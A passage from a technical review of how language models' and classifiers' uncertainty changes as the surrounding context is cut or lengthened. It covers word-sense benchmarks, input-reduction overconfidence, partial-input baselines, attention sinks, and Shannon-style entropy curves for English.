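Maru and colleagues built a test set called 42D to expose this habit. Its 370 items come from the British National Corpus and cover 42 subject areas. The correct sense is never the first in WordNet, and it never appears in SemCor. Liu and Liu used 42D to measure model uncertainty because its sentences are complete, so a classifier that fails on them presumably lacks knowledge.

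They compared the 42D results with those for bare SemEval-2007 words at L = 0. Accuracy was similar, but uncertainty was lower on 42D, especially for wrong answers. They concluded that the classifier underestimates model uncertainty.

The classifier is clearly too confident on 42D, but the size of the gap between the two conditions is hard to interpret because Maru and colleagues selected the 42D items by their answers. A perfectly calibrated predictor that gives the most common sense a probability of 0.8 for each of 100 words will be right about 80 times. On the 20 or so words it gets wrong, its accuracy is zero and its average uncertainty is still 0.2, so it looks badly overconfident even though its probabilities were correct for the original hundred. Choosing items with rare answers likewise makes a classifier that favours common senses look more overconfident. On the bare words, which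 Liu and Liu did not select in this way, favouring common senses often gives the right answer.

The selection may explain most of 42D's difficulty. Maru and colleagues also scored their systems on the 2,525 words in the ordinary test sets for which the first-listed sense is wrong. *BALANCER* (Sumanathilaka, Micallef and Hough, 2026) lists the 42D scores of six of the same systems. The table gives F1 scores, which equal accuracy when a system answers every item.

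| System | All ordinary test words (F1) | Ordinary words, first sense wrong (F1) | 42D (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARES | 77.9 | 50.1 | 41.8 |
| BEM | 79.0 | 50.5 | 53.2 |
| ESCHER | 80.7 | 55.2 | 58.9 |
| EWISER | 78.3 | 49.0 | 43.9 |
| Generationary | 76.3 | 48.4 | 50.2 |
| SyntagRank | 71.7 | 29.5 | 32.8 |

The six systems average 77.3 on all the ordinary words, 47.1 on those where the first sense is wrong, and 46.8 on 42D. Unfamiliar subjects and senses missing from SemCor seem to add little, on average, to the difficulty of rare answers. Their effect might be offset by something else, such as the specialist senses in 42D being easier to tell apart.

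Two further measurements would distinguish between the explanations. One is the classifier's uncertainty on the 42D words without their sentences. If this were close to its uncertainty on the full sentences, the classifier's confidence would be coming from the word alone. The other is its uncertainty on full SemEval-2007 sentences where the answer isn't the first-listed sense, which would keep the type of text constant.

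Liu and Liu repeated the comparison with MP, PV and BALD and reached a similar conclusion with each. For PV and BALD, this means the dropout passes disagreed more about bare words than about 42D sentences. Liu and Liu treat the bare words as a case of high data uncertainty and 42D as a case of high model uncertainty, yet the scores meant to estimate model uncertainty are higher on the bare words. Either hiding the sentence adds substantial model uncertainty, or disagreement under dropout is a poor measure of it. In both cases, their experiment does not separate data uncertainty from model uncertainty.

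Some of the classifier's errors may also come from its training labels. SemCor's creators estimated that about 10% of their labels for words with several senses were wrong. Philippov and colleagues had recent language models relabel SemCor, then retrained three older systems on the new labels without changing their design. The systems' scores rose by several points on tests that had not been relabelled. So mistakes in the training labels can make a classifier uncertain about a clear sentence.

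### When a wider window makes things worse

A wider window does not always improve accuracy. Agirre and Rigau (1995), in *A Proposal for Word Sense Disambiguation using Conceptual Distance*, tested a method that needs no training. It uses WordNet, which arranges noun senses in a hierarchy, with "police department" below "administrative unit". Their program finds the branch where the possible senses of all the nouns in the window are most densely packed, and chooses the senses on that branch. One target word, "operation", has eight senses. In a sentence about a jury praising the operation of a police department, the program picks the sense under "administrative unit", because senses of "jury" and "police department" fall there too.

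Agirre and Rigau ran it on one newspaper text. Precision, the share of its answers that were correct, rose until the window contained 15 nouns, levelled off, and fell once the window exceeded 25. They counted only nouns, and the program could use 464 nouns among the text's 2,079 words, so a window of 25 nouns covers roughly 110 words, much more than the widest partial window in Liu and Liu's sweep.

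With a window of 25 nouns, precision on nouns with several senses was 47.3%, compared with 30% for random guessing. Choosing the most frequent sense was about as precise, though it gave answers for nearly 10% fewer nouns because some had no frequency counts. The text had only 315 nouns with more than one sense, so a small fall in precision could be due to chance.

If the decline is real, it must come from the method, since an ideal predictor would ignore words that don't help. The Agirre and Rigau program can't give a distant noun less weight than a near one. As the window grows, it takes in nouns from other topics, and the program can choose a branch that fits those nouns instead.

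### Word senses in large language models

Recent language models can choose a word's sense without special training if the prompt lists the definitions, so it is easy to ask the same question with and without a sentence containing the word. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) did this with "run". The model had to choose the suitable definition from four: to move fast on foot, to direct a business, a score in baseball, and a short trip. Without a sentence, it put 93% of its probability on moving fast, so its entropy was at most 0.48 bits, compared with 2 bits for four equally likely senses.

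The answer depends on how the model interpreted the question. 93% looks high as an estimate of how often people use the basic sense, but a person asked for "the suitable definition" of a bare word might reasonably give that one. The order of the options could also matter, since moving fast came first in the list. Philippov and colleagues cite earlier work in which the order of definitions influenced a model's choice. Shuffling the definitions would test this, and asking what share of the word's uses has each sense would give an estimate closer to what a context sweep needs.

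Nguyen and colleagues then added sentences that settle the sense, such as one about a batter scoring in the fifth inning. GPT-5 wrote 100 of these sentences for each sense. They scored each sentence by how much it raised the probability of the intended sense, on a scale from −1 to 1. Scores were high for the three uncommon senses of "run", but the probability of the common one had little room to rise. They repeated the test with 100 words that have four senses each, and the rise was statistically significant in all but 7.75% of the 400 cases. Some of the exceptions may be common senses that already had nearly all the probability.

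So a strong preference for a word's common meaning doesn't stop a model from using clear evidence. But an experiment with only two amounts of context, none and a sentence written to remove all doubt, can't show whether the model's confidence is right for amounts in between. A model that jumped to 99% confidence at the first weak cue would get the same score as one whose confidence rose gradually.

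*Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (Başar, Matusevych and colleagues, 2026) studies modal verbs, whose sense can remain ambiguous even in a whole sentence. "Alex must be at school" may state an obligation or a guess about where Alex is. In mostly written American English, about 84% of uses of "must" express obligation or something similar, and about 83% of uses of "may" express a possibility rather than permission. Başar and colleagues checked which group of labelled examples the model's internal representation of the word in each test sentence resembled more.

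| Model and input | "may", possibility | "may", permission | "must", obligation | "must", inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, isolated sentence | 99% | 26% | 99% | 8% |
| Pythia, isolated sentence | 99% | 27% | 98% | 19% |
| RoBERTa, isolated sentence | 99% | 95% | 95% | 87% |
| GPT-2, with a clarifying sentence | 95% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Pythia, with a clarifying sentence | 100% | 90% | 93% | 93% |

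GPT-2 and Pythia process text from left to right, so their representation of "must" in an isolated sentence reflects only the words before it, which in the example is just "Alex". RoBERTa uses the words on both sides, which helps explain its better results on the same sentences. The fallback to the word's common sense therefore appears when GPT-2 and Pythia have almost no context, and it nearly disappears when a clarifying sentence comes first.

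The sentences with clarification are different from the isolated ones, so this is not a proper sweep. Başar and colleagues came closer with recordings of mothers talking to small children, testing the same utterances alone and with up to five preceding ones. For "must", GPT-2's accuracy on inferences rose from 26% to 75%, while its accuracy on obligations fell from 80% to 69%. The mean of the two rose from 53%, about chance, to 72%. The added conversation made the model better at separating the senses and weakened its preference for obligation.

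The reverse experiment hides the word and keeps the sentence. *Is Word Sense Disambiguation Dead in the LLM Era?* (Navigli, 2026) describes a test in which Yae and colleagues replaced the target word with an invented one and offered the original word's senses as options. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, was about 70% accurate on the ordinary task and 56% on this one. Smaller models fell below 40%, not far above chance. Some of GPT-4's success with normal sentences therefore comes from knowing the word and its common senses. Using this knowledge is legitimate, but hiding only the surrounding text does not remove it at any window width.

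Newer models favor a word's most common sense less than the older classifiers did. Navigli reports a score of 77 on 42D for GPT-4o, a 2024 model that scores about 83 on the ordinary test sets. The older systems in the table above scored around 30 points lower on 42D than on the ordinary sets. The best models of 2026 do better still on ordinary text, so they may favor common senses even less.

Further training on labelled senses can make a model favour common senses again. Sumanathilaka and colleagues trained three small language models on SemCor and another sense-labelled collection. All three improved on the ordinary test sets and got worse on 42D. Qwen3-4B, for example, rose from 66.1 to 76.2 on ordinary text but fell from 47.1 to 23.4 on 42D. Because common senses dominate the training examples, the extra training made the models more likely to choose them.

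Balanced information about the candidate senses did help. Sumanathilaka and colleagues built a system that searches the web for two example sentences for each plausible sense, however rare, and adds them to the prompt. This raised GPT-4o's score on 42D from 76.8 to 86.0. When the examples came from SemCor, which has more examples of common senses, the score dropped to 70.3, lower than with no examples. The sentence containing the target was the same throughout, so its ambiguity did not change. The nine-point gain came from supplying something the model lacked, even though it was supplied as extra context in the prompt.

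## Classifiers that stay confident after the informative words are deleted

Liu and Liu's word-sense classifier became less confident as they hid more of the sentence, as a good predictor should. Other classifiers have stayed confident after losing almost every informative word. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, using a procedure called input reduction.

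### Deleting the least important word

Feng and colleagues tested three neural networks, all of an older design than today's language models. One answered questions about a paragraph by selecting a span of its text, and another answered questions about a picture. The third classified sentence pairs from a dataset called SNLI. The first sentence in each pair (the premise) describes a photograph, and the network must label the second (the hypothesis) as entailment if it follows from the premise, contradiction if it contradicts the premise, or neutral if it does neither.

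Only the question or the hypothesis got shorter. The paragraph, picture or premise stayed whole. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the network on the full text x and record its answer y and the probability f(y|x).
2. Compute the importance of each word, which is f(y|x) minus the probability of y when that word is missing.
3. Delete the word with the lowest importance.
4. If the answer is still y, return to step 2 with the shorter text. If it has changed, put the last word back and stop.

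To save time, the researchers estimated each word's importance from the gradient, which measures how quickly the output changes as the numbers representing that word change. They also searched several orders of deletion at once to find the shortest text that kept the answer.

One paragraph describes how John Jacob Astor IV gave Tesla money to develop a lighting system and Tesla spent it on experiments in Colorado Springs. When asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", the network answered correctly with a confidence of 0.78. After input reduction cut the question to the single word "did", the network gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

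The same pattern appeared across three tasks. Questions about paragraphs and questions about pictures both shrank to an average of 2.3 words, and SNLI hypotheses to 1.5. Confidence fell slightly for the paragraph questions and SNLI hypotheses, and rose for the picture questions.

Feng and colleagues then gave the texts to people, using 200 items per task that the network had answered correctly. Input reduction preserves the network's answer, so it was still correct on all of them after reduction.

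| Task | People's score, full text | People's score, reduced text |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a paragraph | 80.6 | 31.7 |
| Questions about a picture | 76.1 | 40.6 |
| Sentence pairs, entailment | 76.4 | 27.7 |
| Sentence pairs, neutral | 55.4 | 52.7 |
| Sentence pairs, contradiction | 76.2 | 60.6 |

The scores are percentages correct, except that the paragraph task gives partial credit for overlapping answers. On sentence pairs, people still averaged 47% across the three labels with the reduced text, compared with 33% for guessing. They could see the whole premise, so even a one-word hypothesis sometimes had meaning. For a premise about a man and woman dancing in the street, the network reduced the hypothesis "Two man is dancing on the street" to "dancing" and still labeled it a contradiction, with 0.71 confidence. Most readers would say that "dancing" follows from the premise.

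The clearest example of lost information is the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" In the paragraph that the question is about, the Panthers practised at San Jose State and the Broncos at Stanford. Input reduction deleted "Broncos" first. The question then fits both teams, so an ideal predictor would have about 1 bit of uncertainty. After the deletion, the network's probability for the first word of its answer went from 0.90 to 0.92, and its probability for the last word went from 0.89 to 0.88.

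Input reduction searches for fragments that leave the network's answer unchanged, so it can't show how confident a network would be on fragments chosen in some other way, such as by distance from the target. The search also makes log loss useless as a safeguard. The network answered every item in the human comparison correctly, so higher confidence always means lower loss. In the Tesla example, the loss falls from 0.36 to 0.14 bits as the question becomes meaningless. An experimenter can use log loss to detect the problem only if they choose the items and the fragments without looking at the model's answers.

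*On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) later tested general-purpose language models, removing words from questions in order of importance and recording the confidence that Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 stated in their answers. On average, the stated confidence fluctuated without consistently rising or falling. Both models are well behind those of 2026, but this fluctuation is as bad for a context sweep as steady overconfidence.

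### Why a fragment has no defined answer

Training determines a model's output for texts like those in the training data, but not what the output should be for "did". Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) formalize this in *Explaining by Removing*. A typical classifier is a function of a complete input, so to get its prediction from part of the input, researchers must first decide how to extend the function. The paper lists more than a dozen ways they have done so, including replacing the missing part with zeros or default values, blurring it, and filling it in with samples from another model.

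Deleting a word is one such decision, and it can make the model overconfident. In the "steep bank" example, the correct probability for a riverbank is 0.10 when the neighbouring words are unknown and 0.06 when "steep" is known to be absent. If an experimenter deletes "steep", a predictor trained on whole sentences treats the word as absent rather than hidden, and gives 0.06. Its entropy is then 0.33 bits instead of the correct 0.47.

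A model can also make the opposite error and stop giving an answer that the visible evidence still supports. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a classifier correctly labels as a tumour. When they black out irrelevant parts of the image, the label changes to "healthy" although the tumour is still visible.

The effect also depends on how words are removed. *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026) compared deleting function words with masking them, which hides the word but keeps its place. Deletion hurt language models more. Unlike masking, it withholds the word's position, which carries information too.

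Feng and colleagues attribute their result mainly to the networks never having learned to be uncertain about such inputs. Versions saved after every pass through the training data behaved similarly, so longer training was not the cause. Ordinary recalibration would not help much, because it adjusts confidence on all inputs without distinguishing the meaningless ones.

Sridhar and colleagues measure the distortion by comparing how often each answer ranks first with full and with damaged inputs. This is a questionable measure for a context sweep, because an ideal predictor would fail it. Given only "bank", the ideal predictor always ranks finance first, although finance is right only 90% of the time. Average probabilities are a better guide. An ideal predictor's average probabilities are the same at every window size, because the true probabilities given each visible text average out to the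 overall frequencies. So if a model's average probability for an answer changes as the window shrinks, on items in their natural proportions, its probabilities are wrong for at least some of the windows. A steady average doesn't prove that they are right.

### Scoring well on part of the input

Some of the confidence on reduced texts may have had a basis in the data. When Feng and colleagues gave 150 reduced SNLI inputs to a network of a different design, its answers matched the original network's 81.3% of the time. Two designs are unlikely to share so many quirks, so both networks had probably learned some of the same patterns from SNLI.

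A partial-input baseline tests for such patterns. An experimenter removes the same part of every item in both the training and test data, then trains a model from scratch on what is left. The fragments are normal input for this model, so unfamiliar text can't explain its accuracy. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) reports 70.1% accuracy on SNLI for a model that sees only the hypothesis, compared with 88.3% for one that sees both sentences and about a third for guessing.

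The hypothesis alone therefore leaves much less data uncertainty than one might expect. This is partly because paid workers wrote the hypotheses to fit a given label, and some of them used particular words when they had to contradict a premise. Such word choices are a dataset artefact, a pattern that comes from how the data was collected and need not hold elsewhere. "Steep" beside "bank" is a real cue because it should work in any text about rivers. Within one dataset, the two kinds of pattern have the same effect on the curve, since an ideal predictor for that dataset would use both. Their effects differ only on text from another source.

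It isn't always clear whether a cue is an artefact. Adding the last noun of the premise raised the hypothesis-only score to 74.6%. When that noun was "camera", the model correctly labelled "The young boy is crying" a contradiction. Feng and colleagues call this an artefact because a person would see no contradiction between the word and the sentence. But people facing a camera are often smiling, so the cue might well hold for other photographs.

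A low partial-input score doesn't prove that a dataset is free of shortcuts either. Researchers showed this by hiding the labels in pairs of code words, with one word in the premise and the other in the hypothesis. For example, A with B means entailment, A with F means contradiction, and A with D means neutral. Either word alone leaves all three labels equally likely, which is 1.58 bits of uncertainty, but the pair determines the label. In a context sweep, uncertainty would stay flat and then drop to zero, as if the last piece of text had resolved a real ambiguity.

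A model with access to an artefact does not necessarily rely on it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this on items that a partial-input model or a simple word-counting model had answered correctly. They kept the target sentence and edited its context so that a different label became correct. For the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert", the original premise put the girl in a green field. The edited premise put her on an ox in the Sahara, which changed the correct label from contradiction to entailment.

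RoBERTa, a language model trained on both the premise and the hypothesis, averaged 73% on the 300 edited SNLI items, while the word-counting model got 16%. So RoBERTa used the premise. But it had scored 91% on the ordinary test, and it scored only 42% when the edit turned a neutral pair into an entailment. It probably still relied partly on the hypothesis alone, unless the edited pairs were harder.

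*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) applies the same approach to language models that judge where an AI agent's attempt at a task went wrong. It moves a suspected cue within the record of the attempt but leaves the error in place, so any change in the judge's answer must come from moving the cue.

For multiple-choice tests, the usual partial input is the list of answer choices without the question. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave such lists to four language models on three tests. In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and test, the model scored higher than it would have by always choosing the letter that was most often correct. The highest score was 58.5%, on a test in which people wrote the right answers and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in writing style may have revealed which answers were right.

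Newer models still score well above chance on multiple-choice tests when they see only the answer options, without the question. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) found this for all 12 models they tested in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, scored 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions that mostly have four options. Letting the models reason first raised their scores in 15 of 36 combinations of model and test.

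The models' written reasoning suggests how they can answer without seeing the question. One hidden question was about exothermic reactions, and its options were a refrigerator, a frying pan, a glass bottle and a car engine. A model chose the engine because it was the only one that doesn't belong in a kitchen. When the experimenters replaced the engine with a gas stove, this strategy no longer worked. At other times the models tried to infer the missing question. On ARC, their guess matched the real question in meaning 83% of the time when they answered correctly, and 9% of the time when they answered wrongly. That gap is large enough to take seriously, even though written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer.

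A set of options can thus carry information about the question. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, prompts the model to guess the missing question as well as the answer, and a second model judges whether the guessed question is close enough. In a context sweep, a prompt containing only the options therefore already provides some information. With four options, an ideal predictor would start well above 25% accuracy, and a model that started at 25% with probability spread evenly would be missing information in the options.

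### Cutting off the first token

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have a more mechanical problem with shortened text. A left-to-right model updates its representation of each token (a word or piece of a word) by taking a weighted average of information from that token and the earlier ones. These attention weights must add up to one, even when no earlier token is relevant. Models learn to put much of the weight on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. *BOS Summary* (2026) reviews this research, including the view that the sink lets part of the network do nothing when it has nothing useful to add.

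Many developers put the same special start token at the front of every training text, and this token becomes the sink. Suppose part of the network gives it a weight of 0.9. If an experimenter drops the token from the model's stored context and changes nothing else, the remaining weights must grow from a total of 0.1 to 1. Every other token then has ten times its usual influence, and log loss can rise sharply.

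A token that is the same in every text carries no information about the target, so I(Y;C|X) is zero and all of this rise would come from the model's own error.

If the experimenter instead reruns the model on the shortened text, the new first token may become the sink, depending on how the model was trained. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) found that a model trained with the start token always in first place lost its sink when that token was missing, while a model trained without a start token formed a slightly weaker sink on whatever token came first.

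Released models can be more flexible. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) swapped the start token with the sixteenth token of each text. In Llama-2-7B, the sink strength at the first position barely changed, from 0.93 to 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1, and another sink appeared at the start token's new position. Swapping is a milder test than removal, though, because the start token stays in the text. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) also notes that models with no start token have a sink at the first position.

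Restoring the start token at the front of every window takes almost no extra computation, so there is little reason not to do it for a model that relies on the token. However, because the token marks the beginning of a text, the model may treat a fragment from the middle of a paragraph as an opening sentence.

### Training on shortened inputs

A more thorough repair is to train on the kind of text that the model will see in the experiment. O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, did this for next-word prediction. They trained small models from scratch on about 103 million words of Wikipedia, with a separate model for each way of damaging the earlier text. Their measure is the share of the benefit of the extra text that the damage removes:

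A = (L_damaged − L_full) ÷ (L_none − L_full)

Each L is the log loss of a model trained for that condition. "None" means the model never received the 512 tokens of extra text.

Deleting everything except nouns from the extra text removed only 20% of its benefit for predicting the next 256 tokens, and keeping verbs as well reduced that figure to 13%. O'Connor and Andreas then repeated the test with a model that was trained on ordinary text and given text with deletions only during evaluation. Deleting words raised this model's log loss considerably, even where the first experiment had found almost no drop in usable information. In those cases, most of the increase came from the input being unfamiliar to the model.

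These percentages are shares of a small improvement, since the full 512 tokens lowered perplexity, another way of expressing log loss, by about 4%, or 0.06 bits per token. Training also didn't remove the models' own error. For more distant text, the models predicted better with only the content words than with everything, which could not happen with ideal predictors. O'Connor and Andreas suspect that the models with the full text had overfitted, learning details that did not carry over to new articles.

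The experiments took roughly 100 training runs. That was feasible for small models, but few researchers could retrain a leading model of 2026 once for each window. Another limitation is that training separate models measures how much a certain type of model could learn from each window, not how uncertain an existing model is.

Fine-tuning one existing model on text with some tokens hidden takes less compute. Sridhar and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two sets of medical questions, hiding each token with probability one half. On their measure of distortion, where zero is best, the fine-tuned model still scored 0.17 and 0.15. The same method brought their image and table classifiers below 0.03.

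The goal of the extra training matters as well. Feng and colleagues trained their networks to give high-entropy answers to reduced texts. Accuracy on normal items hardly changed, and input reduction now left 5.0 words instead of 2.3 in questions about paragraphs. The Tesla question became "spend Astor money on ?", with a confidence of 0.52. But this training makes a network unsure of reduced text whether or not the remaining words settle the answer, so a rise in its entropy during a context sweep would reflect the training. Training on fragments with their true answers is safer, because log loss then rewards confidence where the fragment justifies it.

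Sridhar and colleagues propose an easier repair that adjusts the model's output scores without changing the model. They fit a linear correction that predicts the model's full-text answer from its scores on the damaged text. For four options, the correction has 20 parameters, and it works best when fitted separately for each amount of damage. It raised accuracy on damaged inputs, but it needs the raw scores, which some companies don't provide. It also can't distinguish a harmless deletion from the loss of "Broncos" if both leave the scores unchanged.

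### Filling the gap

The last approach never shows the model a fragment. The experimenter fills the gap with many plausible texts, runs the model on each complete version and averages the probabilities. Covert and colleagues prove that, for a given distribution of inputs, this is the only way to extend a classifier to partial inputs without breaking the rules of probability. If S is the visible part and R the hidden part, then

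F(y|x_S) = Σ p(x_R|x_S) f(y|x_S, x_R)

where the sum runs over everything the hidden part could be. In the "bank" example, the probability of a riverbank is 0.50 with "steep" and 0.06 without it. Weighting these by how often each case occurs gives 0.09 × 0.50 + 0.91 × 0.06, or about 0.10, which is the correct figure for the bare word. The experimenter must average the probabilities before computing the entropy. Averaging the two entropies instead would give the lower uncertainty that remains after checking for "steep".

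The method would probably have corrected the network's overconfidence on the Super Bowl question. With "Broncos" hidden, about half of the plausible fillings would name the Panthers. If the network answered each completed question correctly, its average prediction would be split between the two practice grounds, even though it was about 90% sure when it read the fragment directly.

Covert and colleagues also show that training with missing words leads to the same probabilities if the model learns its task perfectly and the choice of words to hide doesn't depend on the text or the answer. Input reduction and windows that a parser selects after reading the whole sentence both break the second condition.

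Filling the gaps with 20 alternatives for each of eight windows takes 160 runs per item instead of eight, plus the computation to generate the fillings. The fillings must also be realistic, so in practice another language model has to generate them from the same fragment that caused the false confidence. If that model always filled in "Broncos", the false confidence would return. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) compared six ways of hiding words and parts of images from Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model that takes both text and images as input. It left out methods that fill in the image because their results depend on the model that does the filling.

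## Next-word prediction as the preceding text grows

Fragments are less of a problem for next-word prediction than for a classifier trained on whole sentences, because a language model is trained on contexts of every length. The correct answer is also already in the text, as the next word, so an experimenter can record log loss as well as predictive entropy at every window.

### Shannon's guessing experiment

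The first experiment to vary the length of the preceding text used a person as the predictor. Shannon (1951), in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, took 100 random passages of fifteen letters from a biography of Thomas Jefferson. His subject used frequency tables and a dictionary to guess each passage one letter at a time, guessing again until the letter was right. A further test supplied about 100 preceding letters.

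People can't give reliable probabilities for 27 symbols (the letters and the space), so Shannon counted guesses instead. Imagine an identical twin of the subject, who would make the same guesses in the same order. Given only the number of guesses that each letter took, the twin could reconstruct the text, so the numbers carry the same information as the letters. If q_i is the share of letters that took i guesses, the entropy H of the next letter lies between two bounds:

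Σ i(q_i − q_{i+1}) log₂ i ≤ H ≤ −Σ q_i log₂ q_i

The upper bound holds for any guesser. Shannon proved the lower bound only for an ideal guesser, who tries the letters from most to least probable, but he thought it could safely be applied to people too.

| Preceding letters known | Right on first guess | Lower bound (bits) | Upper bound (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 3.19 | 4.03 |
| 1 | 29% | 2.50 | 3.42 |
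| 5 | 58% | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 48% | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 7 | 66% | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 14 | 60% | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| About 100 | 80% | 0.6 | 1.3 |

(Shannon calculated the top two rows from frequency tables.)

Both bounds rise when the sixth letter becomes visible and drop sharply at the seventh, although they should fall steadily for an ideal guesser. This is probably because each row uses a different set of 100 letters. Letters at the start of a word are hardest to guess, and some sets will contain more of them than others.

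Shannon estimated the entropy at roughly one bit per letter with 100 letters of context. He thought structure across paragraphs and chapters might lower it further, though the figures would become more erratic and depend more on the type of text.

In 1990 the German engineer Wolfgang Hilberg replotted Shannon's results on log-log axes and saw a roughly straight line, as Dębowski recounts in *Excess entropy in natural language* (2011). Hilberg conjectured that the entropy of a block of n letters grows in proportion to √n. Uncertainty about the next letter would then fall toward zero as 1/√n, so a reader with enough preceding text could predict the next letter with near certainty.

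Shannon's data gives only weak support for a 1/√n decline, since it has just one point beyond fifteen letters. Between n = 1 and n = 100, the upper bound in the table falls by a factor of 3.1 and the lower bound by 5.3, whereas 1/√n falls by a factor of 10. The guesses also depend on the person making them. *On Hilberg's Law and Its Links with Guiraud's Law* notes that the method can mislead if a person's expectations differ from the statistics of the texts, which is the human equivalent of model uncertainty.

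Dębowski considers zero uncertainty unrealistic and prefers a weaker conjecture, that the information shared by two neighbouring blocks of n letters grows as a power of n. Suppose the entropy of a block is h∞n + cn^β, with β between 0 and 1. The shared information is twice the entropy of one block minus the entropy of both together, which is c(2 − 2^β)n^β. This doesn't depend on h∞, the uncertainty per letter that remains however long the preceding text is, so evidence for the weaker conjecture is evidence about how slowly uncertainty falls, not about the value of h∞.

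### The curve with language models

Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, replaced the human guesser with four language models. They used three public models, OLMo 2 1B from the Allen Institute for AI, Llama 3.2 1B from Meta and Qwen3 8B from Alibaba, and trained the fourth, with 1.7 billion parameters, themselves. Their main test used 30,000 passages from C4, a large collection of web pages. Each passage was 4,096 tokens long, or nearly 20,000 characters, but their own model could process only half that length. For each K, they gave the model the first K tokens of a passage and recorded its log loss and predictive entropy for the next token.

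With 100 characters of context, log loss per character was within Shannon's bounds. It kept falling slowly as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off. Three of the four models had almost identical losses beyond 1,000 characters, though they differed much more below 100. The close match would be surprising if each model had large errors of its own, but models trained on similar web text may share some errors.

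Log loss on Wikipedia also kept falling as the preceding text grew, but on poetry it was much higher and seemed to level off. Scheibner and colleagues could not tell whether poetry is inherently less predictable or the models had been trained on less of it.

They also looked for long-range regularities without a language model, by counting how often each pair of characters occurs at a given distance. In C4, the two characters shared a small but measurable amount of information even when they were thousands of characters apart. The text therefore has long-range structure, but these counts don't show how much that structure should help a predictor. Characters can also be related because they share a topic, without one directly influencing the other.

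The curve also depends on how much the model has been trained. In the paper's own model, log loss at short contexts was near its final value early in training, while log loss at long contexts improved much more slowly. An undertrained model's curve will therefore be too flat, and an experimenter who relied on it would underestimate how informative distant text is.

As context grew, more tokens had an entropy near zero, and these accounted for about half of the fall in average entropy. Some of this near-certainty may come from copying, since long web pages often repeat names, phrases and menus.

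At long contexts, average entropy and log loss agreed closely for every model except Qwen3, whose entropy was consistently lower than its log loss. Its log loss was about the same as the others', so it predicted the text about as well but was too confident. The invented model that overreacted to "steep" also had an average entropy below its log loss.

Scheibner and colleagues don't explain the gap. The most likely cause is distillation, because Qwen3 8B was further trained on the outputs of a larger Qwen model. This trains it to match the larger model's answers instead of the frequencies of words on web pages. They describe Llama 3.2 1B as also trained for chat, by other methods, but it has no such gap. Testing Qwen3 8B before and after distillation would show whether distillation causes the gap. Qwen3 8B's entropy is a poor estimate of data uncertainty even on ordinary text.

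### A curve with no visible floor

If uncertainty keeps falling over the whole measured range, nobody can read the final value off the graph. Suppose that the data uncertainty per character with K characters of context is

h(K) = h∞ + K^(−0.5) bits

The excess over the floor h∞ is 0.1 bits at K = 100 and 0.01 bits at K = 10,000. Each tenfold reduction in the excess takes a hundred times as much text. An experimenter who stopped at 100 characters, where the curve already looks quite flat, would overstate the floor by 0.1 bits.

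The floor is even harder to find when the shape of the curve is unknown. The table compares this curve, which has a floor of 0.6 bits, with the power law 0.7 × (K/100)^(−0.03), which approaches zero.

| Characters of context | Curve with a floor of 0.6 (bits) | Curve with no floor (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 1,000 | 0.632 | 0.653 |
| 10,000 | 0.610 | 0.610 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.601 | 0.531 |
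| No limit | 0.600 | 0 |

Between 100 and 10,000 characters, the two curves differ by at most 0.023 bits. A model's own error could easily be that large and could change with the window.

Measured curves have also been interpreted in different ways. Scheibner and colleagues think their results are consistent with a log loss that eventually reaches zero, though far more slowly than Hilberg's law would suggest. De Giuli (2026), in *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model*, fitted the same curves with a formula that is derived from a theory of randomly generated grammars and includes a floor. The fits gave floors of about 0.7 to 0.84 bits per character for C4 and 1.20 for poetry. The fits were generally good, but for Llama and Qwen the measured log loss was still falling where the fitted curve had almost levelled off.

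No one has measured a single number for the data uncertainty of English. A figure for data uncertainty needs to come with the length of the preceding text, as in "at most 0.9 bits per character given 1,000 characters", or with the formula used to extrapolate to longer text.

### What word order contributes

A falling curve doesn't by itself show that the model is using the meaning of the earlier text. The extra words might only reveal the topic or help the model adjust to the kind of text. Barenholtz (2026), in *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language*, compared intact context with the same words in random order.

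The experiment used 449 documents in ten collections, including novels, news, TED talks and spontaneous conversation, in seven languages. Barenholtz took a 30-token target from the middle of each document and gave Llama-3.1-8B between 0 and 1,024 tokens of the preceding text, roughly doubling the amount each time. Each document's target stayed the same and intact throughout.

For each increase in context, from a tokens to b tokens, Barenholtz calculated the improvement per added token:

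m = (perplexity with a tokens − perplexity with b tokens) ÷ (b − a)

The "contextual persistence" at distance d is m for intact context minus m for shuffled context, where d lies between a and b. It fell roughly as 1/d. The exponent averaged 1.04 across the ten collections and ranged from 0.75 to 1.31. If it were exactly 1, the text from 10 to 100 tokens back would contribute as much in total as the text from 100 to 1,000 tokens back.

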